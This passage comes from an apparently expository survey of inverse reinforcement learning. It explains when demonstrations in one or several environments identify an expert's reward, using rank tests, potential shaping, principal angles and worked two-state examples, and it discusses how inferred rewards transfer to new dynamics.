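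In the gridworld, one simulated expert liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two experts and only a few for the third. Two demonstrations from the third expert were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, while a learner without the other experts' data needed at least 50 even in its best run. A learner that pooled all the demonstrations did well for the expert who liked both metals, but it never achieved a positive score for either of the others. An attempt to extend the idea to neural networks and simulated robots failed because AIRL already performed poorly on the individual tasks.

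### Many experts in one environment

Tran and colleagues have since made this kind of sharing practical for large populations. They study many soft-optimal agents with different rewards in one environment, such as the users of an online platform. Each user sees only a small part of the environment, so inferring each reward separately leaves large gaps. Tran and colleagues assume that every agent's policy is a mixture of $k$ shared patterns. Agent $i$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to

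$$\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)\Big),$$

where the patterns $\phi_j$ are common to everyone and only the weights $W_{ij}$ are personal. If other users have visited a state, their choices there help to determine the patterns, and the learner can then estimate how a user who has never been there would value it. This requires the visitors to each state to be varied enough. If nobody who visits a state differs in some respect, such as how much they care about crowding, the learner can't find out how that preference affects choices there.

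Turning policies into rewards takes the most computation. In the soft-optimal model with known dynamics, this step is linear in the log-probabilities of the actions, apart from a constant term. The learner can therefore do it once for each of the $k$ patterns and combine the results, instead of repeating it for every agent. The log-probabilities also contain a normalising term that differs between agents and isn't a mixture of the patterns. The fast version omits this term, while the paper's error bounds cover the slower version that includes it. Tran and colleagues compared the two and found little or no difference in the rewards.

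The experiments used simulated driving (Highway), navigation with a limited view (FourRooms) and a recommendation system (RecSim). The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states where the learner had not observed the agent in question, with 500 decisions from each of 128 agents.

| Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
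| Separate inference for each agent | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Agents sorted into four groups | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Fitting one reward to all the agents did poorly throughout. The shared-pattern method took only about 1.8 times as long with 128 agents as with 8, and at 128 it was between 4 and 13 times as fast as separate inference with the same reward calculation. All the agents were simulated, so we don't yet know whether real people's choices have such a simple structure.

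The method also uses only a single environment, so it assumes that every agent's average reward over the actions in a state, taken with known weights, equals a known number $g(s)$ that is the same for all agents. An agent whose reward depends only on the state can't meet this condition unless its reward is $g$ itself. The method therefore can't handle the experts in the corridors, who differ only in which places they like, and the learner has to watch them in a second environment to tell them apart.

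## What several environments reveal that one cannot

Observing an expert in a second environment can resolve ambiguities about its reward that more demonstrations in the first never would, but a few ambiguities remain in every environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the two kinds of ambiguity for experts who act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, dynamics and discount factor.

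Amin and Singh proved that two rewards are equivalent exactly when adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number turns one into the other. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units, so a learner doesn't need to know which is the "true" one.

No demonstrations by a perfect expert can rule out the all-zero reward, in any number of environments, because an indifferent expert might happen to behave exactly like one who has preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would then be wrong about the expert who has preferences. Amin and Singh count an algorithm as successful if it finds every non-constant reward up to shift and scale, and they accept any answer when the expert is indifferent.

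They call all of this representational unidentifiability. The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards explain the demonstrations so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In environment 1 of the corridors, "A only" and "both" are two such rewards. With the right environments, a learner can remove all ambiguity of this second kind.

The learner can identify more about the reward if the expert follows a softmax rule and the learner knows $\beta$. Doubling the reward would then make the expert choose higher-value actions more often, and an indifferent expert would choose uniformly at random. The learner can detect both, so only the reward's additive constant remains unidentifiable.

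### What one environment leaves open

Suppose a learner has watched a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, for so long that it knows the policy $\pi$ exactly. The reward may depend on the state and the action. Cao and colleagues proved that the learner can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward will then produce the observed policy and give every state the soft value $v(s)$:

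$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

To prove it, put $v$ into the soft Bellman equations with this reward. The value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s),$$

and the value of the state is

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)} = v(s) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s),$$

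because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the equations. They have only one solution, for the same reason as the ordinary Bellman equation. The expert's policy is $e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - v(s))}$, which equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. In the other direction, any reward with this policy and these values must satisfy $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi = Q - v$, and rearranging this gives the formula again.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The reward consists of $|S| \times |A|$ numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The policy supplies only $|S| \times (|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $|S|$ numbers undetermined, one of which is the harmless constant.

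If two rewards produce the same policy, the formula holds for both, with different values. Their difference is

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s'),$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two sets of values. A change of this form is known as potential shaping. It moves reward along the expert's path without changing what the path is worth. For example, let $w$ be −1 at the beach and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The change takes 1 away from being at the beach and adds 0.9 to every step that leads there. A payment of 0.9 now is worth as much as a payment of 1 one step later, so the expert behaves as before. The learner can't tell whether the expert likes the beach or likes walking towards it.

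The identification results for several environments depend on whether the reward can vary with the next state, $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced shaping in 1999 for rewards that can. The shaping term can then use the state the expert actually reaches, and it cancels out in every environment with the same discount factor. Observing the expert in another such environment therefore can't reveal the term, but the term also does no harm there. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the shaping term has to be an average over next states, calculated with one environment's dynamics. That average is usually wrong in an environment with different dynamics, and the expert's behaviour there reveals the error.

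### Testing a pair of environments

With two environments, the same reward has to satisfy the formula twice, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and unknown values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)v_2(s') = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner knows the right-hand side. The left-hand side is linear in $2|S|$ unknowns, and there is one equation for each state and action.

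Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)w_2(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, so the condition means that no shaping, apart from adding a constant, changes the reward in the same way in both environments. They proved that the two policies then fix the reward up to a constant.

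It is hard to see whether a given pair meets this condition. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. Let $T^m_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $m$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

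The rank can't reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to the reward always leaves both policies unchanged. The matrix for two environments has $|A||S|$ rows, so two actions can be just enough. Each further environment adds a block of $|S|$ columns and raises the required rank by $|S|$.

Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair produced a matrix with the required rank of 35. This is expected because such a matrix loses rank only if its entries satisfy exact equations, which random numbers almost never do. Two versions of a 100-state gridworld also met the rank requirement, although they differed only in whether the agent moved at random 40 percent or 20 percent of the time. Designed environments are more likely than random ones to miss the requirement, since they tend to share structure.

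### Two states and two buttons

The smallest interesting pair has two states, $x$ and $y$, and two actions. In environment 1, $a_1$ stays in the current state and $a_2$ switches to the other. Environment 2 exchanges the two effects. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in both, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 & -0.9 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two rows add up to $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, and so do the last two, so one row is redundant. The first three are independent, because matching the first two entries of the third row requires 10 times the first row minus 9 times the second, which gives a third entry of 18.1 instead of 0.1. The rank is therefore 3, which equals $2|S|-1$, so the pair identifies the reward up to a constant.

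If the learner watches environment 1 twice instead, the right half of the matrix is a copy of the left half. The rank is then 2, and the second round of demonstrations adds no information.

Suppose a soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 1$ gets a reward of 1 in $y$ and 0 in $x$, whichever action it takes. Both states offer the same choice of next states, so $y$ is worth 1 more than $x$. In either state, the action that leads to $y$ is worth 0.9 more than the other, so the expert takes it 71 percent of the time.

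From environment 1 alone, the learner could set $v = 0$ everywhere. The formula then gives a reward of $\log 0.71 \approx -0.34$ for pressing $a_2$ in $x$ or $a_1$ in $y$, and $\log 0.29 \approx -1.24$ for the other two combinations. This reward only copies the expert's behavior in environment 1. In environment 2, the same buttons lead away from $y$ and the expert changes buttons, but a learner with this reward would expect the expert to keep pressing the same ones.

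Watching both environments gives the learner enough equations to work out the reward. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be how much more $y$ is worth than $x$ in each environment. Comparing the two actions at $x$ gives $d_1 + d_2 = 2$, and comparing $a_1$ at $y$ with $a_1$ at $x$ gives $1.9\,d_2 - 0.1\,d_1 = 1.8$. The only solution is $d_1 = d_2 = 1$. Substituting this into the formula shows that the reward is the same for both actions and 1 higher in $y$ than in $x$.

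The pair would fail if $\gamma$ were 0. An expert who ignores the future doesn't care where its actions lead, so exchanging the actions' effects wouldn't change its behaviour.

### The Boltzmann-rational expert

Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues prove their theorems for soft-optimal experts. The argument carries over to the Boltzmann-rational expert. The log-probabilities reveal how far each action falls short of the best one in the same state, a quantity called the advantage:

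$$A(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_b Q^*(s,b) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

Choose any $v$ again and set

$$R(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With this reward, if each next state is worth $v(s')$, action $a$ is worth $A(s,a) + v(s)$. The best action has an advantage of 0, so the state is worth $v(s)$. Therefore $v$ solves the ordinary Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the expert's policy is the observed one. Each $v$ again has exactly one reward.

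With two environments, the equations have the same unknowns and coefficients as before, so the rank test on their matrix is also the same. Only the right-hand side changes, from a difference of log-probabilities to a difference of advantages. In the two-state example the behaviour is the same too, since a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ also goes to $y$ 71 percent of the time.

Published theorems agree with this for a single environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, when rewards may depend on the next state, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that keep the expected reward the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same two changes for the soft-optimal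 expert. A learner can infer different rewards from the same data under the two models, but the kind of uncertainty that remains is the same.

All of this assumes a known $\beta$. If the learner knows only that $\beta$ is the same in both environments, it can find the reward up to a constant and a positive factor, which is the best that Amin and Singh's learner could do with a perfect expert. A perfect expert gives the learner less information, because its policy yields only inequalities between Q-values.

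### When one environment is enough

Two experts in the same environment can also reveal the reward if one is more patient than the other. The patient expert's choices depend more on later rewards, so comparing the two experts' choices separates the immediate reward from what comes later. Rolland and colleagues show that, with two known and different discount factors, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the differences $T_{a_1} - T_{a_2}, \dots, T_{a_1} - T_{a_{|A|}}$ has rank $|S| - 1$. In environment 1 of the two-state example, the only difference has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the rank is 1, as required. The result is hard to apply to people because their discount factors are difficult to find out.

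A deadline can have a similar effect, even with one expert. Cao and colleagues study experts who act for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that doesn't change over time and a known payoff at the end. If environment 1 has two steps and a final payoff of zero, the expert has no future to consider on the last step, so its choices there reveal how much it prefers one action to the other within each state. On the first step, its choices also depend on where it will be next. Subtracting the known preference between actions leaves the difference in value between being in $y$ and being in $x$, which gives the difference between the two states' rewards. The learner has to know how the policy changes as the deadline approaches, which takes many short demonstrations instead of one long one.

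The third possibility is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The formula must then give the same $R(s)$ for every action, so for any two actions

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]v(s').$$

These equations can fix $v$ without a second environment if their rank is $|S|-1$, the same condition as for two discount factors. In environment 1, an expert who goes from $x$ to $y$ 71 percent of the time must value $y$ at 1 more than $x$, and the reward follows.

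The data can also contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Environment 1 gives two equations, one for each state, but only one unknown difference in value. If the expert goes from $x$ to $y$ 71 percent of the time but stays in $y$ only 60 percent of the time, no state-only reward fits. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution that keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

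For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues give a version of the condition that can be checked on a map. Two states are linked if the expert can choose between them from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A single environment identifies a state-only reward if and only if every state is linked to every other. The corridors fail this test. The expert chooses at the junction between A and the first square of the right corridor, so those two are linked, but B is linked to nothing because the expert can only reach it by a forced step. Fu, Luo and Levine had given a similar condition in their work on AIRL, but Cao and colleagues found it imprecise about the role of actions. If transitions are random and there is only one action, that condition can link every state to every other even though the expert makes no choices to learn from.

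### Rewards built from features

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features leaves fewer numbers to find. How much the learner can infer about them then depends on how the expert's options differ in those features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a theorem to this effect for learners who may receive several kinds of feedback. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because its possible trajectories may not differ in every feature.

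In the corridor example, the features are reaching A and reaching B. The expert's options differ by $(0.9, -0.729)$ in environment 1 and by $(0, 0.729)$ in environment 2. From environment 1 alone, the learner can identify only $0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B)$. Together, the two differences span both features, so the learner can identify both rewards. The all-purpose rank test would instead require the learner to identify a reward for every square and action.

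Rolland and colleagues tested the use of features on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and the two environments differ in how volatile productivity is. For an arbitrary reward, the matrix had a rank of 552, short of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. This added three columns to the matrix and raised its rank to 803, the number of columns, so the learner could recover the weights exactly. No unknown constant remained, because no weighted sum of the three features is constant.

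### What the expert can't influence

In the investment model, the firm's actions do not affect productivity. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and show that if the state contains one, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward.

Suppose a commuter's state includes the weather, and add a bonus $u(\text{weather})$ to her reward. The total bonus she can expect depends on today's weather and on how weather develops, and her choice of route affects neither. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't change her behaviour in any city or climate, whatever the discount factor. A learner can infer from her behaviour that she prefers cycling to driving when it's sunny, but not whether she enjoys sunny days.

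Rolland and colleagues used a gridworld with 400 states and wind as the exogenous variable. The ambiguity shrank as they added experts who faced different winds, but it stopped shrinking after four experts. They suspect that this number is related to how many values the wind can take.

The rank in the investment model was 247 too low, but a bonus for each of the 20 levels of productivity, an exogenous variable, guarantees a shortfall of only 19. Another source of the shortfall is that investment changes capital in exactly the same way in both environments. A shaping term based on capital alone therefore has the same effect on the reward in both, and the learner can't detect it. To learn how much an expert values something, the learner needs environments that differ in how the expert's actions affect that thing, but these two differ only in the volatility of productivity.

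### Environments that are almost the same

The rank test is pass or fail, so small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change its result. If a learner observes environment 1 twice and estimates its transition probabilities separately each time, the two estimates will differ slightly, and the matrix will probably pass the test even though there is only one environment.

Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. If every estimated transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one (in spectral norm), the true environments are sure to pass if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is above

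$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is always zero here because of the constant. The error $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions.

For the two-state pair, the second smallest singular value is 0.2 and the threshold is $1.8\,\varepsilon$, so an error of up to 0.11 in the transitions is acceptable. If environment 2 is replaced with one in which the two buttons work as in environment 1, except that each has the other's effect 1 percent of the time, the rank is still 3 and a learner with perfect data could still identify the reward. But the second smallest singular value falls to 0.013, which lowers the acceptable error to about 0.007.

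In the worst case, an error in the estimated policies' log-probabilities also distorts the estimated difference in value between $x$ and $y$ about 130 times as much as it would with the full exchange. Cao and colleagues say more generally that a theorem about exact identification is of little practical use if the equations are badly conditioned, so that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. Villin and colleagues add that these theorems don't provide a way to choose environments when demonstrations are expensive.

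### What the posterior does with the rest

For a Bayesian learner, rewards that produce the same behaviour in all the observed environments have the same likelihood. Split the reward into a part $k$ that affects this behaviour and a part $u$ that doesn't. The likelihood depends only on $k$, so

$$P(k,u \mid D) \propto P(D \mid k)\,P(k)\,P(u \mid k), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(u \mid k, D) = P(u \mid k).$$

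Given $k$, the posterior for $u$ is the same as the prior, however many demonstrations the learner sees. The learner's beliefs about $u$ can still change if the prior links $u$ to $k$, but that change comes from the prior's assumptions.

In the corridors, suppose the expert's reward is 1 for both A and B, and the learner's prior for each reward is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited observation of the expert in environment 1 would establish only that $0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B) = 0.171$, which many pairs of rewards satisfy, including $(1, 1)$ and $(0.19, 0)$. The posterior mean would be 0.11 for A, with a standard deviation of 0.63, and −0.09 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.78. More data from environment 1 would not reduce this uncertainty. Observing the expert in environment 2 as well would fix $R(B)$ at 1, and the equation would then give $R(A) = 1$.

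The earlier learner, with $\beta = 5$ and three candidate rewards, could distinguish "A only" from "both" in environment 1 only because its prior limited each place's reward to 0 or 1. If the prior had also included a candidate with a reward of 0.19 for A and 0 for B, the learner could not have distinguished that candidate from "both", however many trips it observed.

We can therefore use a prior to choose among rewards that the data can't distinguish. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) take this approach in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that change over time. The ambiguity is much worse in this setting because each time step adds its own $|S|$ free numbers. The authors look for the simplest reward that fits the data, using one of two definitions of "simplest".

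In the first, the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as a single reward explains the policy throughout it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. In the second, the rewards at all time steps are mixtures of a few unknown features, so a matrix with these rewards as its columns has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, which is a convex problem.

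They tested the first method on a 25-square grid with 50 time steps and five changes in the reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five. With estimated policies it needed a great many demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, more rewards are consistent with the estimates, and the method selects one that is too simple. On grids with new walls or sticky squares, rewards inferred by the second method predicted the expert's behaviour almost as well as the true reward did. Two older methods did worse, and on the grid with walls they were worse even than copying the expert's old policy. But the true reward in this test really was a mixture of two features. If an expert's preferences are more complicated, the simplest reward that fits is still only one of many,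 and the demonstrations can't show that it's the wrong one.

### How quickly the data settle the rest

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show how many demonstrations a learner needs to learn the parts of the reward that affect behaviour, for soft-optimal experts who act for a fixed number of steps. They also extend the identification theorem for a single environment to continuous states and actions. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes in situations that have probability zero.

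If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the shape of the loss function shows which weights the learner can find by minimising it. The loss is completely flat in directions that don't affect behaviour and curved in all others. The flat directions don't depend on the true weights. With several environments, the losses add up, and so do their curvatures. Curvature is never negative here, so the total loss is flat in a direction only if every environment's loss is flat in that direction.

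When no direction is flat, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning, which measured how well the learner imitated the expert, shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the $1/n$ rate in deterministic environments if the model of the expert is correct. When transitions are random, they don't know whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the best possible accuracy, partly because the log-likelihood may no longer be concave.

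These guarantees give little weight to errors in directions with little curvature, so a learner can meet them and still be far off about a part of the reward that hardly affects the expert's choices. In the corridors, for example, with $\beta = 5$ and a reward of 1 for B, the expert goes right in environment 2 about 97.5 percent of the time. The learner needs about 300 trips there to estimate $R(B)$ with a standard error of 0.1. A more careful expert, with $\beta = 10$, makes a mistake only once in about 1,500 trips, and the learner then needs about 2,800 trips for the same precision.

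## Using the inferred reward in a new environment

An inferred reward can be wrong and still good enough for a new environment. Suppose a learner has watched a Boltzmann-rational expert in environment 1 of the corridors long enough to know $0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B)$ exactly, but not $R(A)$ or $R(B)$ separately. If both corridors become one step longer, going left is worth $0.81\,R(A)$ and going right is worth $0.6561\,R(B)$. The new difference is 0.9 times the known one, so the learner can pick the better corridor and predict how often the expert would pick it. In environment 2, where a wall closes off A, the choice depends only on $R(B)$, which the demonstrations do not determine.

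Transfer therefore requires inferring only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment. It fails when one of those parts had no effect on behaviour in the old environment.

### How a harmless change becomes an incentive

Potential shaping can make an inferred reward differ from the true one without changing behaviour in the observed environment. If that environment has dynamics $T_1$, the learner may end up with

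$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

In a new environment with dynamics $T_2$, the harmless shaping term would contain $T_2$ instead. Writing $Tv$ for the expected $v$ of the next state, we can split the reward into

$$\hat R = R + \big(v - \gamma T_2 v\big) + \gamma\,(T_2 - T_1)\,v.$$

The part in the first brackets still has no effect, but the last part rewards the agent for actions that now lead to states with a higher $v$ than they used to.

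The pair of environments with two states and two buttons shows how severe this problem can be. The true reward is again 1 in $y$ and 0 in $x$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the learner has observed only environment 1 and has chosen the shaping $v(y) = 0$ and $v(x) = 10$.

| State and action | Shaped reward | Next state in environment 1 | Next state in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $a_1$ | 1 | $x$ | $y$ |
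| $x$, $a_2$ | 10 | $y$ | $x$ |
| $y$, $a_1$ | 1 | $y$ | $x$ |
| $y$, $a_2$ | −8 | $x$ | $y$ |

In environment 1, the best plan under both the shaped and the true reward is to go to $y$ and stay there. From $x$, this plan earns $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$ in shaped reward, while staying in $x$ earns 10. The true returns are 9 and 0, so the gap is 9 under both rewards.

In environment 2, an agent that stays in $x$ collects 10 at every step, for a total of 100. If it starts in $y$, it presses $a_1$, moves to $x$ and never leaves. Its true return is 1, from its single step in $y$. It could have earned 10 by pressing $a_2$ at every step and staying in $y$.

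The extra term is 9 for every action that leads to $x$ and −9 for every action that leads to $y$. A reward of 9 now is worth as much as a reward of 10 on arrival, so in environment 2 the agent behaves as if the rewards were 10 in $x$ and −9 in $y$. If $v(x)$ were $c$ instead of 10, these rewards would be $c$ and $1-c$, so any $c$ above one half would reverse the agent's preference. No amount of data from environment 1 can rule out such a $c$.

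Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave an early version of this argument in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They called a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. They proposed inferring a reward that depends only on the state, which works if the true reward also depends only on the state and the observed environment meets a further condition. In their simulations, such rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

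They also state that only rewards that depend on the state alone can be disentangled. This is too strong, because shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches is harmless under all dynamics. Changing the discount factor causes problems even for rewards of that kind. For rewards over states and actions, the extra term then becomes $(\gamma_2 T_2 - \gamma_1 T_1)v$, which is usually nonzero even if $T_1 = T_2$.

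### When two environments suffice for a third

Rolland and colleagues found an exact condition for transfer from two observed environments to a third. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from the rank test for the first two environments, and $M_{123}$ the matrix for all three. Every reward that fits soft-optimal experts in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{123}) = \operatorname{rank}(M_{12}) + |S|.$$

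The third environment adds $|S|$ unknowns, the values of its states. If the rank also rises by $|S|$, the ambiguity does not change, so the learner would gain no new information about the reward by watching an expert in that environment. All the remaining candidate rewards must then imply the same expert behavior. If the rank rises by more than $|S|$, at least one candidate leads to a suboptimal policy there.

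They tested this on the gridworld whose state includes the wind, where the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. With four experts, each acting under a different wind distribution, the condition held. The recovered reward clearly differed from the true one, but it led to the optimal policy under a wind distribution that the learner had never seen.

In the investment model, two environments with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 don't identify the reward, yet the inferred reward transferred successfully to a third with a volatility of 0.6. The higher volatility doesn't alter how investment affects capital, so shaping based on capital stays harmless. The size of a change therefore matters less than whether it affects something on which the candidate rewards differ.

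Their condition can also hold when only the discount factor changes. Observing two experts with different discount factors in one environment is enough to predict how an expert with any third discount factor would act, if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the expert ends up in the same place whichever of the two actions it takes first. The prediction also worked on a grid, where moves commute except at the edges.

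The results above apply to a single specified target environment. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite their earlier proof that exact transfer to every small variation of an environment requires identifying the reward up to a constant. A learner that doesn't know exactly which environment it will act in must therefore identify the reward this precisely or accept some error.

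### Angles between environments

With finite data, a pair of environments that passes the rank test may still not be enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, and a soft-optimal expert who gets a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. The pair passes the rank test however small the increase is. But when the increase is small, the expert's choices hardly depend on the reward, so the expert's behavior in both environments looks nearly optimal even under the opposite of the true reward.

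A learner that adopts this opposite reward does badly in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and the agent in state 0 can choose to stay or leave. The agent nearly always stays in state 0. Averaged over the two starting states and including the entropy bonus, it loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for the third environment puts the choice in state 1, but the loss of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

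To measure how much a second environment helps, they compare the directions in which each environment leaves the reward undetermined. In each environment, these directions are the shaping terms $v - \gamma T v$, which form an $|S|$-dimensional subspace of the space of all rewards. The principal angles between the two subspaces describe their relative orientation. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and it is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle that remains after setting aside that shared direction. It is above zero exactly when the pair of environments passes the rank test.

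Suppose the learner finds a reward under which each of the two experts is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal. The best policy for this reward is then within

$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. $C$ depends on the entropy bonus, the range of rewards and the discount factor, among other things. Geometrically, each environment confines the reward to a strip along its undetermined directions. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small area, but at a narrow angle the overlap is a long sliver.

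$\theta_2$ is about 84 degrees for the pair with exchanged buttons and 0.57 degrees for the near-copy of environment 1, in which the buttons swap effects 1 percent of the time. Other things being equal, the guarantee is about 18,000 times weaker for the near-copy.

The bound is much more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the loss in one. For the pair with exchanged buttons, the paper's formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by about $3 \times 10^{18}$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$, and both starting states are equally likely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and leave open the question of when they can be improved.

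Their experiments support the comparison. They recovered rewards from two experts on a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger winds made $\theta_2$ larger, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but relabelled actions.

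A learner with only one expert can transfer its reward to a similar environment, and the error depends on the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) had already proved a guarantee for sufficiently similar environments in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Villin and colleagues prove that when the learner can choose the environments in which it watches the expert, the transfer error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ over $n$ rounds of demonstrations.

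### Estimating the reward and the new environment together

The learner often must also estimate the dynamics of both environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has $n_1$ recorded steps from a soft-optimal expert in a source environment and $n_2$ from any agent in the target environment.

They must first choose among the rewards that fit the expert. Like Tran and colleagues, they fix the average of the actions' rewards in each state, using chosen weights called an anchor. For example, the learner can set the reward of one action, such as giving no treatment, to a known value. An anchor selects one reward but doesn't test whether it is the true one, and the wrong anchor can make the transfer fail. In the two-button example, a common convention makes the two actions' rewards sum to zero in each state. The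 learner then infers from environment 1 a reward of 0.45 for the button the expert prefers and −0.45 for the other. In environment 2, the preferred buttons lead to $x$, so the learner acts as if $x$ were worth 1 and $y$ worth 0, and more data would reinforce this mistake.

Once the anchor is fixed, the obvious procedure is to estimate the reward in the source environment and then plan with it in the target, which Hao and colleagues call the modular method. Their alternative, the coupled method, solves the equations for both environments at once. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. When the fit in the source is imperfect, the amount by which the fitted values violate the source's Bellman equation passes into the target reward under the modular method, but cancels to first order under the coupled method. Errors in the estimated dynamics affect both methods.

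For both methods, the squared error of the soft Q-values in the target environment is, with high probability, at most

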